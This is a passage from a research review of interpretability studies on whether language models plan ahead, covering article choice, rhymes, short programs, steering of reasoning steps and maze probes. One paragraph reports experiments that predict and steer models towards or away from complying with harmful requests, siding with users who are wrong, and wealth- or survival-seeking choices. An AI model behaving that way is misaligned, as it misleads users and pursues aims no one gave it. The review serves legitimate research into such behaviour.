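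They then set the planning features to zero in sentences the model had got right, which made the correct article less likely. In sentences it had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the correct article became much more likely. Both effects appeared almost only in "an" sentences, presumably because "a" is the default and doesn't depend on these features. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally reduced performance somewhat, but amplifying them did not improve it.

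Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often choose the wrong article without intervention. Far fewer planning features are active when these models fail on an "an" sentence than when they succeed. The connection from noun to article seems to exist already, but the models do not activate the noun strongly enough to use it. Hanna and Ameisen call such circuits nascent.

### Ruling out a direct push

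These results might have a simpler explanation. The direction of the "accountant" feature might directly raise the score of "an" because the two words often occur together. If some other mechanism promoted both "a" and "an" wherever an article was due, this small increase would be enough to select "an" without any intermediate step.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all others at their original values, so that the change could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, with zeroing the planning features doing less harm and multiplying them by five now hurting performance as often as it helped. Most of the planning features' influence on the article therefore passes through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

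A further check used the opening fragments of unrelated children's stories. Amplifying the planning features often made the model write the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. This suggests that the features do not promote the article directly, since it should then have appeared in the stories too. The result also limits the finding, because the features lead to an article when the sentence already calls for one but do not make the model build such a sentence around the noun.

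The same interventions change the verb in the subtraction task, even though "is 1 dog left" is hardly a stock phrase. This makes it less plausible that a model treats "an accountant" as one long word and is merely starting to write it.

The mechanism is clearer in Chinese than in Spanish. Spanish nouns take "el" or "la" according to gender, but recall for "la" never rose above 0.6. Few planning features were active in the Spanish sentences, and changing them had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "a loaf of bread", and the noun determines which one. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word switched to the expected one in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect.

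### A new rhyme after the same kind of line

The couplet experiments used 985 first lines on 43 topics. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting shared vowels as rhymes. The model mostly retrieves the rhyme near the end of the second line, as the circuits described earlier suggested. The experimenters confirmed this by amplifying features that normally signal that a line is about to end, a few words into the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

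To test for planning, the researchers edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair result given that they normally rhyme only about 60% of the time. Steered lines also diverged from the original wording sooner than lines the model had only resampled with some randomness.

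Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the different words in the steered line prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the steered line and the original one, gave each shortened line back to the model while still steering at the end of the first line, and counted how often the model finished with the new rhyme. If the steered words led up to that rhyme, the model should have finished the steered line with it more often than the original, but the two rates were about the same. With steering switched off, the model completed the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

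This is forward planning without backward planning. The edited features cause a particular rhyme several words later, but the experiment found little sign that they also cause earlier words that make that rhyme easier to reach. A writer who chose words freely and looked for a rhyme only at the last word would produce the same pattern.

It also shows that this definition of forward planning is easy to meet. Features for the sound "-ayed" are active after "stayed" because the model has just read that sound, and they count as forward planning even if the model only looks back at them later. In couplets, only evidence of backward planning can distinguish a plan from a remembered cue.

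### Steering towards a word in prose

A few of the couplet circuits instead contained a feature that promoted one specific word and was active shortly before that word appeared, often at the end of a short phrase. One such feature promoted "night" while the model was writing "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the model uses these features to plan a phrase at a time, and tested them on fragments of children's stories, where there was no particular reason for the model to plan those words.

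They amplified the features to three, five or seven times their normal strength and counted a continuation as a success only if it contained the target word, stayed coherent up to that word, and adapted the words before it. In one success, a story that had continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". In both cases, the words added before the target suit it and would be odd without it.

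Even in the 14B model, at most 10% of outputs passed all three tests. The larger models were better at including the target word and adapting the context, but their outputs were no more coherent. Stronger steering often put the word where it did not fit or made the model repeat only that word. As in Jacopin's experiments, steering can make a word more likely without any plan. Even the successful outputs may require little planning. Hanna and Ameisen guess that the features boost short, familiar phrases that end in the target word, though they are quite uncertain. That would still be backward planning by their definition, but only over two or three words.

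### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning with the articles "a" and "an", using the averaging method from their rhyme experiments. They paired ten nouns that take "an" with ten that take "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". They wrote questions that strongly suggest each noun, and neutral questions that either noun in a pair could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

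Each steering vector was built from the questions for two paired nouns and added at a single position at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun made both that noun and its matching article more common. Steering from "eye" to "heart", for instance, led to more answers with "a" and fewer with "an". Steering worked better on neutral questions than on those that strongly suggested the original noun, where it recovered only a fraction of the target noun's normal frequency.

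The article shift is evidence of preparation, but it is less tightly controlled than Hanna and Ameisen's test. Every "heart" question calls for "a" and every "eye" question calls for "an", so the vector contains that difference along with the difference between the nouns. It could therefore change the article directly, without acting through the model's representation of the noun. Maar and colleagues did not freeze the intermediate steps to rule this out. Steering also worked best in most cases at the last word of the question, where the vector may change what the model takes the question to be about.

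A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B shows that this concern is real. Maar and colleagues asked subtraction questions whose answer was either 1 or 3 and began the reply with "Now there". When the true answer was 1, steering towards 3 produced the verb "are" in 52.8% of cases but never the number 3. The vector changed the verb without changing the answer that was supposed to determine it. Steering from 3 to 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%.

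The one striking success came on a question in which 4 of 7 keys had been lost. Steering made the model write "is" 93% of the time and the wrong answer "1" 58% of the time. Simply writing "is" into the reply never produced "1", so the vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. But the test set had only ten questions for each answer, and if this question was one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the average change from "are" to "is".

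### Planning in short programs

Code is a more natural setting for planning than rhyme because an early choice of method can determine what a program needs several tokens later. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Google's two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoder features and did not fix in advance how far ahead a plan should reach.

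The procedure works backwards from a finished output. Suppose the model is about to write one token, and a different token appears later in the output. A feature shows planning for the later token if it passes two tests. First, its direction must promote that token, meaning that the token ranks near the top when the direction is converted into scores over the vocabulary. The second test suppresses the feature by subtracting a multiple of its direction from the activation, then lets the model write the rest again. The next token and at least one token between it and the later one must change, and the later token must no longer appear at all.

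They call it improvisation if the feature promotes the later token but has an effect only immediately before the model writes that token. They leave a case undecided if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense, or if the later token already occurs in the prompt, because the feature may then only reflect attention to that earlier occurrence.

Because testing every feature at every position would take far too long, the procedure first finds, for each token, a set of features that preserves at least 60% of the model's original prediction. This set usually contains 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. The procedure keeps the features that promote some later token and suppresses them in groups. For groups that pass, it steps back through earlier positions to find where the effect begins.

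Nainani and colleagues first gave the instruction-tuned model the carrot line from the Claude experiment. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no feature passed both tests at any token. One group of features in the circuit responded to fragments of sound, and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The result comes from one poem, but it is consistent with Jacopin's failure to change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in the base version of the same model.

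The programming tasks came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of short Python exercises with tests. Among the first 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, the procedure found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label. Within a single program, the model could plan for one token and improvise the next, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which it would do.

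In the most convincing case, the model had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. The program began with "digits.sort()", and a feature promoting "sort" was active before the model wrote "digits". When the experimenters suppressed that feature, the program began with "max_num" instead, never sorted the digits and failed its tests. The word "sort" does not occur in the prompt, and choosing "digits" makes sense as preparation for it.

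A second case is more doubtful. The model had to sort pairs by their second element and wrote "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])". Suppressing features that promote "1" replaced the comma after "marks" with a closing bracket, which ended the function call before "1" could appear. Perhaps the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1", but the result would have been the same if the features merely promoted the comma. Freezing intermediate features, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would help to distinguish these explanations.

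A third case, a formula for tetrahedral numbers, has a more serious problem. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the formula's "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". At "find", the model has not yet read which function it must write, so its activations there cannot contain a plan for this formula. Their appendix also gives the suppressed token as "1", which occurs in the prompt, so under their own rule they should have left the case undecided. The "1" may be a copying error, but there are only 13 planning cases, so one doubtful case matters.

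### What instruction tuning changes

Nainani and colleagues then gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base model. It solved all 11 on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it had planned. Six failures spread at random over the 24 tasks would all land in the planning group only about 1% of the time. The difference is probably real, though the planning tasks may simply be harder.

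The base model did show signs of planning, sometimes for the wrong thing. On the tetrahedral task, it had features promoting the correct "2" and others promoting a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the experimenters suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. On the digits task, it took the maximum and never sorted. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans rather than creating the ability to plan. The doubts about the tetrahedral case also apply here, but the suppression result is still interesting because removing one option was enough to recover the right program.

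The other two studies partly agree. Maar and colleagues found stronger steering effects in instruction-tuned models on neutral questions. Hanna and Ameisen found that the effect of tuning depended on the task. Base models were slightly better at choosing "an" in sentences that define a word, while tuned models were much better at choosing "is" in the subtraction task. They suggest that training data explains this, since definitions resemble ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

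### Universal, emergent or intermittent?

The three studies appear to contradict one another. Maar and colleagues say implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen say it emerges as models get larger, and Nainani and colleagues found that one small model plans only some of the time.

| Study | Evidence required | Where the intervention acts | Models |
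|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes a later word, and the words before it shift accordingly | The most effective layer and position near the end of a line or question | 23 models, 1B to 32B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | One representation causes both the later word and the words that prepare for it | The last token of the prompt, or the end of the first line | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B |
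| Nainani and colleagues | A feature promotes a later token, and suppressing it changes the tokens on the way and removes the later one | Any position where such a feature is active | Gemma-2-2B, base and tuned |

None of these studies relies on decoding alone. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a paper on story generation, points out that decoding may pick up information that only helps with the current prediction. The studies differ in what evidence they require beyond decoding.

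Much of the two studies' disagreement over articles comes from how they score success. Maar and colleagues look for a shift in how often a model writes "a" or "an", while Hanna and Ameisen check whether "an" is the model's top choice. Qwen-3 4B often fails the second test, yet amplifying its planning features makes "an" much more likely. Maar and colleagues would probably count this as planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen find only a nascent circuit. Both results describe a model with a weak connection between the planned noun and the article.

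The two studies also used different prompts. Maar and colleagues always showed the model two worked answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane". Hanna and Ameisen showed one example drawn at random from their dataset, so about three in four of their prompts contained an "a" and no "an". A small model that tends to copy its examples would do worse on Hanna and Ameisen's prompts. This could partly explain why the smallest models never wrote "an", but neither study tested how much the difference matters.

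Model family is another confound. Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen3, and small Qwen3 models seem to be unusually weak at such tasks. When Ma and Rui patched the last word of a first line, the rhyme switched in 15% of couplets for Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 37% for Gemma 3 1B and 59% for Llama 3.2 1B. A threshold of several billion parameters in one family is therefore weak evidence of where the threshold lies in another.

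The position of an intervention can change the conclusion even within one model. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that Gemma 2 2B had a planning site like Claude's. Injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at the last token before the rhyme word, whereas the site in Claude was the line break. Jacopin later corrected the claim after finding that intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The follow-up experiments also found that random features tend to have their largest effect at that last token, so an effect there shows mainly that the output is close by.

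The claim that planning is universal has a similar weakness. For most of the 23 models, the rhyme steering used to support it worked well only at the last word of the first line, where the vector may simply change the rhyme cue. The results on grammatical articles avoid part of this problem because the article comes before the noun, but they show preparation over only a very short distance.

Distance and task probably explain most of why models plan in some cases and not others. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in training text and easy to get right. The same model could then prepare an article or a call to "sort" and still improvise a rhyme. They also suggest that planning develops slowly because a model always receives the correct previous word during pretraining, even if it would have chosen the wrong one, so it is penalized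 little for failing to prepare. Training on a model's own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, might create more pressure to plan.

But the procedure may cause some of the intermittency. Nainani and colleagues could label only 24 of 60 tasks. Their first test detects a plan only if a feature promotes the exact later token, so it would miss a plan that the model represents as a sound, a topic or a general method. Their second test can detect a plan where there is none, as the comma example shows, so the counts of 13 and 11 are both uncertain.

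After these adjustments, the studies still disagree about couplets. Maar and colleagues found that the words before a rhyme favour it in every model they tested, including when they had steered the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that the words written under steering did not favour the new rhyme. The two tests also differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for the missing word, so the second line was the only clue. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer it, so the model could take the new rhyme from there whatever the second line said. If the last two or three words before the rhyme prepare for it only slightly, the effect would be clear in the first test but could easily disappear in the second.

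The two groups also used different edits. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features by a rule that misses a fair number of them, so part of the old rhyme may have remained and still shaped the line. The other group used an averaged steering vector, which does not depend on finding each feature. Running both tests on the same steered lines would show whether the method explains the conflict, but neither group has done this. So far, the couplet evidence for models of this size supports a little preparation near the end of a line. It is much less clear that the whole line is built around its last word.

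## Steering backtracking and other steps of written reasoning

The experiments on rhymes, articles and code look for plans that a model never writes down. Reasoning models write out much more of their work. Before answering, they produce a long chain of thought in which they try an approach, express doubt about it and sometimes start again. These steps are closer to a planning process than a rhyme word is. Because they appear in the text, researchers can label them and make a steering vector for each kind.

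Earlier work compared only whole answers. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, made a vector for "reasoning" by contrasting solved tasks with wrong answers or with strings of random characters. The vector improved accuracy on some small tasks, but a contrast with random characters cannot isolate any particular step of reasoning.

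### A vector for each kind of step

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained to imitate its reasoning. They collected chains of thought for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label six kinds of step: restating the task, deducing, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking, which means abandoning the current approach for another. For example, in a model's reasoning about a riddle that asks what has cities but no houses (a map), a sentence that began "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" counted as backtracking. Uncertainty and backtracking made up a larger share of the distilled models' text than of ordinary models' text.

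For each kind of step, they averaged the activations over the labelled text and the token just before it, where the model may be turning to that step. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector just before a labelled step would change the model's next-token probabilities. Measuring this directly would require a separate run for every layer and example, so they used attribution patching, a cheaper approximation:

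ΔL ≈ v · ∂L/∂h

Here L measures the change in the probabilities, and the gradient ∂L/∂h measures how sensitive L is to each number in the activation. The estimates peaked in the middle layers. Some early layers of the Llama model also scored highly, but the researchers skipped them because the vectors there resembled the model's representations of individual words. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 of 32 in that model.

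They then steered three models on 50 unseen tasks. Adding the vector for a step increased the share of the text that GPT-4o labelled as that step, and subtracting it reduced the share. They did not report whether steering changed the accuracy of the answers. GPT-4o made some labelling errors, and the vectors for uncertainty and backtracking pointed partly in the same direction.

Good examples of behaviour such as backtracking are hard to find because a prompt cannot reliably switch it on and off. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after selecting the points in the text that carry a genuine signal and removing question-specific content from the activations.

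### Backtracking or just "wait"?

Labels for backtracking depend heavily on wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a feature could separate reasoning from other text by responding only to the word "wait". Amplifying that feature would make the model write "wait" more often, and the text that follows might look like reflection.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025) avoided part of this problem by taking activations from before the backtracking began. In the distilled Llama 8B model, the best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They also ran the same text through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and made a second vector from its activations.

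The base-model vector triggered backtracking in the distilled model about as well as the distilled model's own vector. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation.

To check whether the vector merely raises the probability of "wait", they multiplied it by W_U, the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token. They then averaged the scores for the relevant tokens:

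s(v) = average of (W_U v)ᵢ over all tokens i that contain "wait" or "but"

The base-model vector used for steering, taken from layer 10, had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective at causing backtracking. Directly making the word more likely therefore does not explain the effect.

The vector could still make "wait" more likely indirectly, through its effect on the layers after layer 10. Ward and colleagues also measured the effect of steering by counting "wait" and "hmm". They found this count an acceptable indicator of backtracking, but a steered model could write those words without changing its approach. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also starts from the word "wait" and searches the distilled Llama model for features that strongly influence whether it appears.

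The vector is also a poor probe for backtracking, because it is present in much of the model's ordinary reasoning and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that the vector is one of several signals that can trigger backtracking. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, but the increase was smaller than with the vector.

### What the base model already has

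If fine-tuning reuses what the base model already has, steering should improve a base model's reasoning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by combining a base model with a reasoning model. The base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations identifies the kind of reasoning step, and the matching vector steers the base model. They trained these vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token.

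They measured how much of the accuracy gap the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and a reasoning model trained from the same base 95.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three sets of mathematics problems, average recovery was 76%, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of these models, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the original vectors do more than change the style of the text.

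Recovery was only 11% for distilled models, which learned from another model's reasoning. That figure matches the published results only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

One of those four is the distilled Llama 8B model that Ward and colleagues studied, and its recovery was close to zero or negative on every set. The two findings are compatible, since base Llama may contain a direction that the distilled model uses as a cue for backtracking but lack the later steps that turn the cue into useful reasoning. Alternatively, the researchers may not have found the right vectors for the distilled models. Even the successful hybrids needed the reasoning model to run alongside and choose when to steer.

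### Confidence and second looks

Much backtracking happens after the model has already reached an answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In 84% to 89% of the chains of thought, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer 4.7 to 8.6 times on average, depending on the model.

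The researchers suspected that low confidence leads the model to reconsider its answers. After each proposed answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the model's rating from the probabilities of the digits. They subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence vector. For comparison, they made a commitment vector by subtracting the average activation at answers the model later reconsidered from the average at its final answers.

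The commitment and confidence vectors were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, but they changed the probability that a word such as "wait" or "but" came next about equally well. When converted into token scores, the commitment vector mainly lowered the scores of "But" and "However". In one model, the confidence vector raised the score of "flawless" and lowered that of "questionable". The confidence vector also strongly changed the reported confidence, while the commitment vector barely affected it. The effect on backtracking therefore probably involves more than a preference for particular words.

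Cheng and colleagues also rewrote proposed answers in more confident language. This had little effect on the chance that a backtracking word came next, while steering at the end of the original sentence greatly reduced it. But adding a second, confident sentence was more effective than steering at getting the model to finish soon, so wording also matters.

There is less evidence that the models normally use this direction. In two of the three models, activations lay further along the direction when the model was about to commit to an answer. The third, a distilled model, showed no such correlation, although steering worked on it too.

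### Is the length set in advance?

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model sets the length of its reasoning before it begins. They recorded activations at the marker that opens the chain of thought and trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens the model would write before its answer. On mathematics problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 in models of several sizes.

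They then subtracted the average activation for the easiest problems from the average for each of four harder levels. The four vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.99 and were longer for harder problems. Adding the average of these vectors made the chain of thought longer, and subtracting it made the chain shorter without changing the length of the final answer. Adding it also made the marker that ends the chain of thought less likely, which accounted for much of the effect.

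This is good evidence that information available before the reasoning starts affects its length, but weaker evidence that the model plans a length. A probe that detects difficulty would also predict length, because harder problems usually take more steps. The vector itself is also a contrast between hard and easy problems. Making the end marker less likely at each step would lengthen the text even if the model had stored no target length.

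*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that changing one of the first tokens of a response, for instance to "Okay", "Let" or "To", could greatly change both length and accuracy on the same problems.

### Steering by prediction

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, used probes to predict what a model would eventually do. The behaviours they tested included refusing harmful requests, siding with a user who was in the wrong, and choosing options associated with wealth or survival. When they sampled ten responses to each prompt, 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the test, led to the behaviour in some responses but not others.

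To find where the outcome becomes likely, they cut responses off after each sentence and sampled ten continuations. They labelled each sentence with the share of continuations that showed the behaviour. In one example, responses that began "Okay, so I need to" complied with a harmful request 70% of the time, compared with 40% for those that began "Alright, so I need to".

A linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence predicted with 64% to 91% accuracy whether the behaviour was more likely than not to appear. A probe trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared, did much worse on earlier sentences. Kortukov and colleagues argue that ordinary steering vectors have the same limitation. Researchers usually make them from finished answers, so they may represent signs that a behaviour is present rather than signs that it is coming.

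In the steering method, the model writes several candidates for the next sentence, a probe predicts how likely each is to lead to the behaviour, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest probability, without changing the model's activations. In the distilled Llama model, this lowered the share of answers that preferred a short-term reward from 46.2% to 5.1%, or raised it to 88.9%.

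In that model, adding averaged vectors raised perplexity in 9 of 12 cases, while choosing between sentences raised it in 1 of 12. The new method also worked on another model, gpt-oss-20b, in three tests where activation steering broke almost all of the model's output. But when the researchers used the new method to steer gpt-oss-20b towards wealth-seeking, 18% of its responses broke the required format. In QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger than the new method.

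The probe's predictions are useful for choosing text, but the same information may not determine what the model does. A person or a second model might make similar predictions from the text so far.

### Editing the expected doubt

*VERS* (Vitenko, November 2026) studied backtracking with natural language autoencoders, the method used to change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the couplet experiments. Vitenko trained a small autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B. Its descriptions of activations usually end with a prediction of the upcoming text, and Vitenko edited that prediction.

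The edits came from one correct solution to a competition problem, which had 35 paragraph breaks followed by words such as "Wait" or "But". At each break, Vitenko replaced the prediction with one in which the derivation simply continues. As with "mouse", the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and original descriptions gives a vector, here δᵢ for break i. Vitenko combined the 35 vectors into one:

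N = average of δᵢ/‖δᵢ‖ over the 35 breaks, rescaled to length 1

During later problems, the program adds N at paragraph breaks once the model has written 256 tokens. The main setting was α = 1, with α again measured relative to the length of the activation. Before averaging the edits, Vitenko tested them one at a time at α = 0.25, at breaks in other solutions, and checked whether the next paragraph opened with doubt:

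| Added at the break | Doubt, where the original continued normally | Doubt, where the original said "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the intended effect where an effect was possible. Averaging the edits gave less predictable results. A vector made from doubt edits at the same 35 breaks did not reliably increase doubt, perhaps because the model was already about to express it there. Subtracting N at a quarter of the main strength nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs.

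The averaged vector N also did more than suppress words. In a test on 150 questions, N and a vector made by ordinary averaging and subtraction each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with a doubt marker. But N shortened the median chain of thought by 55%, while the other vector shortened it by only 27%. Counting English doubt markers can miss checks. In one example, the model went on checking in Chinese after Vitenko blocked the English markers.

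It is still unclear how much the descriptions contributed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the autoencoder scored 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on reasoning. Vitenko did not test whether handwritten sentences about checking and continuing, passed through the reconstructor, would produce an equally good vector.

### Shorter reasoning and wrong answers

A change in style matters less if the answers stay the same. Three of the studies measured both length and accuracy over whole responses:

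| Study | Model and problems | Change in length | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | −45.8% | −0.82 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | −31.3% | −3.05 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B, competition problems | −14.1% | −7.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Three 32B models, five benchmarks | −8.4% to −20.0% | −0.4 to −2.3 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Five models, three mathematics benchmarks | longer | +0.46 to +2.35 |

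On easy problems, most of the extra checking is unnecessary, and removing it may not require steering. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to be concise shortened its GSM8K responses by 34.9%, with almost no change in accuracy. Shortening responses reduces accuracy more on harder problems. Within MATH-500, Vitenko's method had no effect on accuracy at the easiest level but lowered it by 8.2 points at the hardest.

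The timing of steering also matters. When Cheng and colleagues added the confidence vector from the start, Olmo 3 32B fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. When they waited until the model had written 5,000 tokens, it scored 79.2%. Adding the vector early may stop a model from reconsidering a choice that the rest of the solution depends on.

Encouraging longer reasoning improved accuracy slightly. The largest gain Sheng and colleagues report was 5.83 points on AIME 2024, or fewer than two of its 30 problems. Stronger steering brought no further gain and sometimes reduced accuracy.

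Vitenko tried to remove only the unnecessary checks. A probe on the activations predicted whether a useful check was about to begin with an AUC of 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a vector made only from unnecessary checks was almost identical to one made from useful checks. Skipping steering wherever the probe predicted a useful check gave no better accuracy than skipping it at the same share of breaks chosen at random, and it saved fewer tokens. The activations contain some information about which checks are useful, but these vectors seem to control how readily the model makes checks of either kind.

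Models can revise an answer without writing about it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that carry out intermediate steps in their activations rather than in words. It counted backtracking when a model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then another for at least three, and finished with the second. The models backtracked on 32% of questions and were more accurate on those. In 72% of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The models seem to have been moving away from superficially attractive answers.

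Vitenko applied a similar test to written reasoning by making Qwen3-1.7B give an answer before and after each passage in which it expressed doubt. Only 1.8% of these passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41%, the answer was right both times, and in most of the others it stayed wrong. Written backtracking is therefore a poor measure of how often a model revises its answer, and a vector that increases backtracking may lead to very few extra revisions. The best evidence that steering can affect the reasoning itself comes from the hybrid models, where steering toward the right kind of step at the right moment raised accuracy substantially.

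## Plans inside models that solve navigation and block-stacking problems

It is easier to say what a model's plan should have been in a maze or block-stacking problem than in a chain of thought, which rarely has one correct next step. These problems have a goal, a set of possible states and a short list of legal moves, so an ordinary search program can find the best sequence of them. Researchers can compare that sequence with what the model does and with what they decode from its activations.

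### A map and a route in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B text mazes with one token per cell. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and each was fully visible to the model. At each step the model reasoned in writing, chose to move up, down, left or right, and received the updated maze.

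The model chose the best moves less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, but including a useless object did. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

To test whether the model represents the maze, the researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after the written reasoning. Each probe received an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell held a wall, open space, the goal or the agent. Applying a probe to every cell produces a map of the maze. Using activations from before the reasoning, a probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% in 11 × 11 mazes, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe in mazes of that size. The hidden-layer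 probe found most goals and agents but also gave those labels to neighbouring cells, and it was less reliable on walls. Its best guess for the location of the goal or agent was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes.

Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the probes as a sign that the model encodes the maze non-linearly. The comparison is too unfair to the linear probe to show this. For a cell at (x, y), that probe's score for "goal" has the form

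score = w · h + ux + ty + b

where w, u, t and b are fixed after training. A new maze changes only h, which raises or lowers the score of every cell by the same amount. The probe therefore ranks the cells in the same order in every maze, and could not follow a moving goal even if h contained the goal's coordinates in the simplest linear form. A linear probe that predicted the coordinates themselves would be a better test. When the researchers predicted the distance to the goal instead, the linear probe did nearly as well as the other, with average errors of 3.4 and 3.2 steps before reasoning.

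After the model reasoned in writing, the accuracy of the map decoded by the probes fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to predict. The researchers trained a small transformer as a probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. It predicted the first five moves together better before reasoning, but even then got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the layout and the longer route towards the immediate move.

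The shift towards the next move is fairly clear, but the evidence that the model plans a longer route is weak. With 300 test trajectories, 7.3% is at most 22 correct predictions. Random guessing would score only 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because routes through a maze often continue in one direction. The model also reasons again before every move, so a probe might predict the fifth move from the map without the model having planned it. To check whether the probe was solving the maze itself, the researchers varied its size and found that the largest version was not the best, but a larger probe may have overfitted the 3,000 training trajectories.

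On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze decoded by the probe, which suggests that the model sometimes chooses moves that fit an inaccurate internal map. At every maze size, however, its moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one, so the probe does not recover exactly what the model uses to choose its moves.

None of these probe results is causal evidence. The one causal test used pairs of 7 × 7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or goal and shared no best move. Patching activations from one maze into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23 changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs. Patching all layers at once changed the move, but this replaces almost everything the model has computed at those tokens, so it is weak evidence about where a plan might be.

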